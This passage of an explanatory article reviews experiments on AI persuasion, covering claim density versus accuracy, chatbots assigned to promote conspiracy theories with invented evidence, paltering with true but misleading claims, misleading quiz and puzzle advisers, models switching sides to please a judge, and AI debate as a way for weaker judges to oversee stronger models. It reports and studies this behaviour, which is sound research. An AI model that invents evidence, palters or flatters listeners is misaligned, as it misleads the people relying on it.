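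A score based on individual claims doesn't account for what the claims leave out. The AI system in the town debate would have scored perfectly, because none of its claims would have prompted the software to check for the closed motorway. The score also gives every claim the same weight, so getting the year of a law wrong counts as much as inventing a death toll. And since most of the 707 stances were policies that people judge partly by their values, a chatbot's accuracy doesn't show whether it was arguing for the right side.

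### Methods that raised persuasion and lowered accuracy

Across all the models, the software rated 81% of claims accurate. That share varied a lot depending on the researchers' instructions to the models.

The most persuasive of the eight strategies was an "information prompt", with instructions to lead with the most compelling evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, and cite studies and experts. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories and describing other people's opinions worked less well. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the basic prompt.

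Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt worked because it raised claim density. When they compared the strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions they tested, and for 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

But the extra claims were less reliable. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. At those rates, 25 claims from GPT-4o under the information prompt would include about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims under the other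 prompts would include about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones. The information prompt therefore exposed people to about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they remembered.

Other changes to the models had mixed results. The table gives each change's effect in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
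|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Drafting several replies and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training further on earlier conversations that had been unusually persuasive | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power | +1.8 | +5.0 |

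The last three rows cover open models that the researchers had trained to hold conversations. In the first two rows, persuasion rose and accuracy fell, which is the trade-off the researchers warn about. In the last row, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the trade-off isn't universal. A likely explanation is that larger models contain more knowledge, whereas a model pushed to make more factual claims has to include ones it is less likely to get right, though the experiments didn't test this directly. Among companies' own models, larger ones weren't always more accurate. GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of the much older GPT-3.5.

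To estimate what somebody could achieve by combining the methods, the researchers used machine learning to select 500 conversations whose mix of model, training and prompt they predicted would be the most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance. The system made an average of 22.5 claims in each, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation overall had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

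### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Two explanations fit these results. False claims might be especially persuasive, since someone who invents a statistic can make it as striking as they like. Or the number of claims might persuade people, with errors as a side effect, because a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. If the second explanation is right, a developer could remove the errors without making the system much less persuasive.

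Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That is some evidence against the first explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, from about a quarter. A model that fabricated most of its evidence might have had quite different results.

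Their second test used all the conditions in the experiments, with an equation of this form:

average change in opinion = constant + b × number of claims + c × number of inaccurate claims

If the total number of claims stays the same, each extra inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so c is the difference between the persuasion associated with an inaccurate claim and that associated with an accurate one. If falsehoods were especially persuasive, c would be positive. Across four datasets, c was not significantly different from zero in two and was clearly negative in the other two. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion and an extra inaccurate one with almost none.

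The most negative value of c came from a set of conversations that included several very small models. The smallest got more than half its claims wrong, and it probably argued badly in other ways too, so inaccuracy in that set may partly be a sign of a weak model. The equation also describes averages for whole conditions, and nobody assigned individual claims to be true or false. Still, in both tests, falsehood gave these systems no extra advantage, although neither test shows that it made them less persuasive.

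### AI systems against elite debaters

The best evidence on whether listeners notice errors comes from a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by a team that overlaps with the first. These used a similar design but had people compete with the AI systems. The toughest opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy stances that everyone argued about, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. They chatted by text with strangers who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

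The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, about the same as the average AI conversation in the 2025 experiments. The AI systems they were compared with, which were newer and all had the information prompt, moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 8.2 more than randomly chosen members of the public. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, they found no one who was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems.

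The team then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The team also slowed the AI system down and shortened its messages to match the debaters' speed and message length. The table compares each group with AI conversations in the same experiment, which is why the debaters' gap before coaching is larger than 4.6 points. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase after coaching.

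| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | n/a |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 4.2 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | Between 4 and 5 | 4.1 |

Coaching may have helped the debaters a little, but the improvement could be due to chance. Restricting the AI system removed its lead over the coached debaters, so its advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast. It would lose some of that advantage in a spoken debate with equal speaking time.

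The researchers attribute the advantage to claim density. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. The fit was equally close among the human groups alone. When the AI system had to write less, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding it was.

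However, this account doesn't easily explain why the slowed AI system in the table was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, despite making more than twice as many claims. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim, or also persuaded them in some other way. The restrictions also changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so we can't tell which one mattered. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, found that the AI system was much less persuasive without facts, but that cutting its claims by about a third made no detectable difference. Facts clearly help, but beyond some point an extra one may add very little.

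Listeners were poor at telling which facts were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Their sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the differences in persuasion between groups, compared with 89% for the total number of claims.

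This appears to conflict with the third experiment from 2025, in which inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing to persuasion. In the later data, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion. Neither analysis can establish cause, and with only 13 group averages, one unusual group could shift the result. But if people were catching many mistakes, the correlation between error and suspicion would probably be higher than 0.05. If they weren't, rewarding a system for persuasion alone does little to make it accurate. Some AI models in these experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so accuracy seems to depend more on how companies build and instruct a model than on the people it talks to.

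### How long the effects last and whether people act on them

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the debater experiments rated the same stances again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

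An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, but it suggests that participants hadn't just moved the slider to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to move it the same way months later. Because the effect faded quickly, persuasive effects from different studies are comparable only if the researchers measured them after similar delays.

People may also change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found that those with the largest effect on attitudes didn't have the largest effect on behaviour. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst for getting them to act, for example by signing a petition.

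Facts about what a donation would achieve can work better. In the last of the debater team's experiments, an AI system gave people such facts about Save the Children, and the researchers then offered them the chance to donate some of a £1 bonus. The AI conversations raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while conversations with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' conversations had a detectable effect on a new donation.

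### The accuracy gap between candidates' chatbots

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues measured persuasion and accuracy around real elections in a 2025 *Nature* paper. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The system had instructions to stay polite and factual. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

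Conversations in favour of a candidate raised support for that candidate by 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Support rose most among people who had opposed the candidate. An experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs found much larger effects, above 10 points. Most people had presumably heard far more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, so a few minutes of argument about the candidates was less likely to tell them anything new.

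The participants also knew that the system would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, whereas the models in the 2025 UK experiments had instructions not to reveal their purpose. This difference could explain some of the gap in effects, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the intent to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive.

Most claims in the election conversations were accurate. But in all three countries, and with different models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots were exploiting imbalances in the models' knowledge.

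Such an imbalance could arise in several ways. A model learns to argue for a politician partly from what that politician and their supporters have said, so it may repeat their errors. In the two televised debates of 2024, CNN's fact-checker counted far more false claims from Trump than from either opponent. The models may also have been trained on less good material in support of right-leaning candidates. Or the software that scored the claims may have relied on left-leaning sources, which would make the gap look larger than it was. Scoring thousands of statements reduces the problem of journalists choosing which ones to check, but it doesn't remove a bias in the sources.

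Whatever the cause, two campaigns that used the same model with the same instructions could spread different amounts of false information. A model's overall accuracy score would hide this difference, because it averages over both sides.

### Why more facts did not always help

The strongest challenge to the claim-density account is a Yale study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. It compared the information prompt from the UK experiments with a plain instruction to persuade and found no difference in persuasiveness on average.

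The models included in the average differed widely. The table shows the second experiment, from November 2025, in which each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on either a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The figures are the extra percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with a control group.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
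|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The drop for GPT-5 is the most convincing difference, because GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. The evidence that the prompt helps Claude and Grok is weaker, because their gains were small in both experiments and could be chance.

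Chen and colleagues think the results differ from the earlier ones mainly because they tested different models. That is probably part of the answer, but the same prompt had made OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive in the UK. The issues also differed. The UK experiments covered hundreds of stances, including many that participants had probably never thought about, while the Yale team used two that Americans have argued over for years. Prompting a model to find new facts helps less when people have already heard most of them. The Yale team's main results also count only whether a person supported the policy, so they miss a shift from weak to strong support, which would have raised the score in the UK. The team reports effects on the full five-point scale in an appendix.

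The conversations suggest another reason. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of them for ten persuasion strategies. The information prompt made the chatbots cite more sources and numbers, as intended, but also appeal less to moral values. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as call their state representative, and this strategy was associated with the largest changes in opinion. The information prompt may therefore have led GPT-5 to use more facts and less of a strategy that worked better for it. This would fit the UK results, since facts could increase persuasion while the prompt as a whole reduced it.

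The ratings don't fully support this explanation. Even within a single model and prompt, conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than those with fewer. But a chatbot may cite more evidence to someone who is resisting, and suggest calling a politician only to someone who already agrees. That would make evidence look less persuasive than it is, and calls to action more persuasive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies may be responses to how receptive people were. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign the strategies at random within each model.

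Every model in the debater experiments had the information prompt when arguing about policy, so if GPT models do argue better without it, those experiments may have understated how persuasive they can be. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy might also be weaker for GPT models, because a model that uses fewer statistics to persuade has fewer chances to get one wrong. The Yale team's strategy ratings don't cover accuracy, so they can't show whether the plain prompt, which made GPT-5 more persuasive, also made it more truthful.

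## Experiments that assign AI to argue for true or false claims

Counting an AI system's false claims doesn't show whether it would persuade more people if it argued for something true. In the town debate, the system supported a false conclusion with accurate claims, and a careless system could support a true conclusion with invented statistics. Comparing people who chose to defend true conclusions with people who chose false ones doesn't settle the question either, because the better speakers may have picked the true side.

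Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the side at random. For example, for each person who is unsure whether the town's speed cameras work, a coin toss could decide whether an AI system argues that the cameras prevent crashes or cause them. Neither side then has a better speaker or more easily persuaded listeners, so the difference between the system's success rates for the two sides is its truth advantage, apart from chance variation. Researchers have to know the right answer, so they have mostly used conspiracy theories and quiz questions.

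### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued, so most had about as much room to move up as down. Each then chatted with an AI system that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The researchers also used software to fact-check the theories. It classed 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

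The first three studies covered 2,724 people and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers used a version of the model without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign of a truth advantage. In the second study, the ordinary version of GPT-4o, also allowed to invent evidence, produced similar results. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

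One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation then rebutted the false claims, and confidence dropped to 10%. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory got a correction like this. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. But the researchers also told these participants that the system had probably misled them, and someone who uses a misleading chatbot in ordinary life won't usually get a personal rebuttal minutes later.

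Participants thought more highly of the system when it argued for the conspiracy theory. In the first study, they rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the arguments against, and said they had learned more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more. They had picked theories they half believed, so arguments against those theories were less pleasant to hear. They also would not have seen invented evidence before. Training a model on ratings like these would reward it for promoting conspiracy theories.

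The average shifts were similar, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first study, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The arguments for a theory mostly convinced people that it might have some truth to it, while the arguments against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

That may help explain the one clear truth advantage in the fourth study, which tested four newer models on 1,272 people. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory changed the posts a lot, while arguments for it had little effect. Someone who has gone from 55% to 68% confident may still not be sure enough to tell their friends. But the posts were imaginary, so nobody risked embarrassment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely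 refused to promote the theories, although it had the same instructions as the other models.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third study, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this study with the first two. The accuracy columns give the average score, from 0 to 100, that an AI system with web search gave to the checkable claims supporting GPT-4o's side.

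| GPT-4o's instructions | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 65 | 77 |
| Ordinary model, may invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 68 | 87 |
| Ordinary model, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 86 | 90 |

With the new instruction, the accuracy scores for the two sides were only 4 points apart. An earlier version of the paper averaged the scores for all the factual statements in a conversation and got about 90 for one side and 91 for the other. A fact-checker who took the claims one at a time would have rated the two systems almost equally accurate, even though one was leaving people more convinced of something false.

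Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context or put two true statements side by side so that a reader connects them. For example, someone arguing that the Moon landings were fake could say that the American flag seems to ripple in the footage, that NASA no longer has the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, and that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. The speaker would only have to leave out that a horizontal rod held up the flag and that television networks kept recordings of the broadcast. All three statements are true, so software that checks claims one at a time would find no errors.

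The instruction still cut the rise in belief by more than half, for at least two reasons. First, most of the facts about a false theory count against it, so a model that can't invent evidence has less to use in its favor. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% in the second study to 5.9% in the third. The instruction took little away from its arguments against a theory, which were already mostly accurate.

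The other reason is that the model sometimes didn't really argue for its assigned side. According to the earlier version of the paper, this happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory. It often began by supporting the theory, then drifted into arguing against it as it laid out the facts. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by about 14 points. When the researchers excluded them, along with the matching conversations on the other side, the truth advantage fell from about 6 points to about 3.

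The comparison between the second and third studies is weaker than the comparison within each, because the researchers recruited different people for the two, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. The instruction would help a company that wants its chatbot to be truthful, but somebody using a model to spread conspiracy theories could leave it out.

Models don't seem to palter much when they are free to lie. Jones and colleagues, whose experiments allowed models to say false things, found 51 conversations out of 3,563 in which the persuader made misleading statements but no false ones. But a model may palter without being told to mislead anyone. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Paltering is hard to spot even for people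 who are looking for it. When two researchers in the Jones study labelled the same conversations, they agreed less about misleading statements than about any other feature they coded (kappa = 0.36).

### Right and wrong answers on a quiz

Conspiracy theories are unusual, and people who half believe one may differ from people who are merely unsure of a fact. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions on subjects such as trivia and optical illusions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human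 persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the persuader's assigned answer.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it argued for false claims.

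The paper also reports compliance, the share of cases in which people chose the answer the persuader argued for. For Claude, this was 88.6% when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. People working alone already chose the right answer about 40 points more often than the wrong one, so Claude's arguments account for only 2 or 3 points of that 43-point gap. Measured by the change in correct answers, the wrong side did slightly better, since Claude raised the share of correct answers by 12.2 points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when arguing for the wrong one. The two calculations should agree, but the paper's figures for compliance and accuracy don't quite match. Both put the truth advantage, in percentage points, close to zero.

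Claude's effect per person available to convert was much larger when it argued for the truth. Of 100 answers that people would give alone, about 30 are wrong and 70 right. Claude corrected a net 12 of the 30 (41%) when it argued for the truth, and turned a net 15 of the 70 (22%) wrong when it argued for falsehood. The counts measure how much good or harm a persuader does to a whole group, and the percentages measure how hard each person is to move. Many of the people with wrong answers were probably guessing, and someone who is guessing is easy to move in any direction, so the 41% doesn't prove that true arguments were more convincing in themselves.

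In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 showed a similar pattern, raising accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowering it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point per question. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people heard Claude argue for a wrong answer but stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who resisted a human persuader in this way showed no such drop. So quiz takers apparently caught some of Claude's falsehoods and became warier of it, though it still led at the end.

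### Learning whom to trust

Experiments by Jones and colleagues are less encouraging about what people learn. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, that the researchers had chosen because intuition often misleads. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half its day-10 size? The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. Average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, about what guessing would produce.

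Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. To establish a track record, the adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some people, and for a wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with the person's original answer, whatever its record. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

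The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Confidence runs from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%.

| Experiment | Average confidence at the start | Told the answers? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

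People who got feedback followed the bad adviser less. Without feedback, the track record made no clear difference. In the last row, people followed the always-wrong adviser more often than the always-right one, but the 10-point gap could easily be chance. In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, even if it had been right until then, so the people who followed it gave up correct answers they had felt almost certain of.

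In the second experiment, participants said that the bad adviser had made incorrect statements more often than the good one, but then followed both equally. They also started out trusting their advisers. In the fourth experiment, where the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Human advisers persuaded 50%.

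Feedback showed people that an adviser was unreliable but not why. In the first experiment, they thought it likely that the adviser that was always wrong had made honest mistakes, and about equally likely that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead people.

### Why starting confidence matters

To test whether the advisers were more persuasive when they were right, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, taking the 677 in which a model disagreed with the person. They used only first and fifth conversations, in which the side the model took didn't depend on its record. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. Nearly all of this difference came from people who had been confident at the start.

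The first two rows below are estimates from this pooled analysis. The other two are results from the fifth conversations of the fourth experiment, where people's starting confidence averaged about 90%. The last column shows how sure an observer who started at 50% should be that the adviser was right after learning only that it won.

| Adviser and listener | Success, right answer | Success, wrong answer | Truth advantage | A win moves 50% to |
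|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, listener 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1 point | 50% |
| Model, listener 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 17 points | 56% |
| GPT-5, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 15 points | 55% |
| Another person, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 32 points | 66% |

Even when a model persuades confident listeners, its success is weak evidence that it was right. The advantage arose because people who were confident and correct were hard to persuade. People who were confident and wrong were persuaded almost as easily as those who were unsure, perhaps because they had no good reply when the adviser explained their mistake.

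Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject did know more about it, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted best.

Part of the truth advantage may come from models giving in. Across the experiments, they abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations where it was false, and in one conversation out of 1,467 where it was true. On the sourdough question, the model defending day 5 gave up 54% of the time, because doubling a number a few times shows that day 5 is wrong. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model gave up. Excluding the 12 pooled conversations in which a model conceded made the overall truth advantage slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, but strengthened the effect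 of confidence.

The human advisers' larger advantage could be chance, because the difference between them and GPT-5 wasn't statistically significant. If it is real, one explanation is that GPT-5 was good enough to make either side sound convincing. The human advisers often argued poorly even for the truth, making false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a correct answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One of them wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall" (it is more than five). A fact-checker would have rated that claim false, even though it supported a correct answer.

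### Models arguing against their own view

When a language model argues more persuasively for true claims than for false ones, the reason may be that models argue better for what they would say by default. A good model usually answers factual questions correctly, so researchers who assign it the true side are mostly assigning the side it would have chosen anyway. If this explanation is right, a model that had learned something false would have the same advantage when it argued for the falsehood.

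*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* separates a model's belief in a claim from the claim's truth by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models 300 of these questions repeatedly, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. They treated those answers as each model's own view. Each model then argued for and against its view to a judge, sometimes as a lone adviser and sometimes against another model. Models did better when arguing for their own view, even without an opponent.

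The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it tended to favor the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it. When a question came up again with different speakers, it picked the same side between 78% and 86% of the time. Models trained on similar text probably favor many of the same answers, so a model defending the side it favored may often have been arguing for the side the judge already favored. The study can't rule this out because it had no human judges.

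A different judge, GPT-5-chat, nevertheless gave higher marks to the arguments against a model's own view, especially for clarity and relevance. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt how far this applies to AI systems. A simpler possibility is that the two judges favored different qualities in an argument. But the result resembles the conspiracy experiments, where people gave higher marks to the arguments for a false theory but did not change their beliefs any more in response. In both cases, ratings of argument quality were a poor guide to which arguments had persuaded.

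Unlike the models in the other experiments, these models could also choose a side. Before each debate in which the models took turns and each session as a lone adviser, the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the model and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side. A chatbot that behaved this way with the public would mostly tell people they were right, and its success rate would depend on how often they were right.

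### Why the studies disagree

Starting confidence probably explains most of the difference between the conspiracy experiments and the advice experiments. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose belief was between 25 and 75. On the scale in the advice experiments, where 0 is a pure guess, none of them was more than 50% confident. Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among people this unsure, so the two sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. The instruction to be accurate produced an advantage among equally unsure people by limiting what the speaker could say, which didn't require the listeners to know anything.

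How much a listener can check depends on the topic. Anyone willing to do some arithmetic can work out the sourdough question during the conversation, but someone chatting about a secret government programme can't test an invented document. A falsehood about a conspiracy should therefore be easier for a model to defend than one about doubling. Topics also differ in how much people want a particular answer to be true. Few people care which answer to the sourdough question is true, so these experiments can't show how the same models would do on a question tied to someone's politics or religion.

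The studies also differ on whether people learn from experience. Liu's quiz takers grew warier of an AI system after resisting its false arguments, while participants in the advice experiments who got no feedback did not. The quiz warned people that their partner's help might not be useful, and the advice experiments warned them that the adviser might be wrong, but only the quiz paid for correct answers. Participants in the advice experiments therefore had less reason to keep track of who had misled them. Outside a laboratory, people often have a reason to care about the answer but can't quickly find out whether the advice was right.

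Being able to answer back may help too. Some participants in the third advice experiment got only a one-line hint that claimed a particular answer was correct, without any argument. Among participants who had no feedback, hints persuaded people 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, compared with 81% and 48% for conversations. This suggests that discussion gives people a chance to notice what is wrong with a false answer, although the first conversations in that experiment showed no clear advantage for the truth.

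In the quiz, the conspiracy chats and the advice experiments, however, only the listener could object. A listener who had never heard of the rod in the Moon flag couldn't have asked about it, and nobody else in the conversation had a reason to mention it.

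## Experiments that use AI debate to find a known answer

A second AI system arguing for the opposite answer would have a reason to mention the rod. Researchers have tested whether this helps by having two debaters defend opposing answers to a question whose correct answer is known, then asking a judge who knows less than the debaters to choose. These experiments are the most direct test of whether a debate outcome is evidence of truth, because researchers can check whether each choice is correct.

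### Win rate and judge accuracy

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measure a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, which is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They measure judge accuracy separately.

Suppose model A debates model B 200 times, and each defends the correct answer in 100 of the debates. The judge picks A 80% of the time, whether or not A is defending the correct answer. The judge is then right in 80 of the debates where A has the correct answer and in 20 of those where B has it. Model A has an 80% win rate, but the judge is right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

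Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. The copies are equally skilled, so if the judge is right 60% of the time, the correct answer must have been easier to defend or the judge must have already known something about the question. The truth advantage would be 20 points, the difference between the correct side's 60% win rate and the other side's 40%.

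To find out how much the judge already knew, researchers also ask judges to answer before the debate or without one. Many add a consultancy condition, in which they assign a single adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right in 50% of cases.

### Stories the judge has not read

Most early experiments used reading comprehension questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one- and two-turn debates between people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that these debates did not make judges significantly more accurate.

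Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

The judges competed on a leaderboard, with this score for each session:

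score = log₂(probability the judge gives the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 80% sure of the correct answer scores −0.32, one who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who is 80% sure of the wrong answer scores −2.32. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. They were right in three-quarters of the consultancies, but confident mistakes and long sessions lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by answering 50% at the start and stopping.

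In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater could have quoted that evidence. In debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had often overlooked something useful in the story. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judge accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no detectable benefit. GPT-4 was bad at finding quotations and at lying, which made it less likely than a human consultant to mislead the judge.

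Khan and colleagues used a similar set of stories with better AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge, without telling it which answer was correct. An AI judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

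This is some of the best evidence that rewarding AI systems for winning could favour true answers. A likely reason is that a story contains more support for the correct answer, so a debater who gets better at using the text gains more when defending that answer. Consultants, by contrast, already argued well for correct answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell.

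### When the judge can see the evidence

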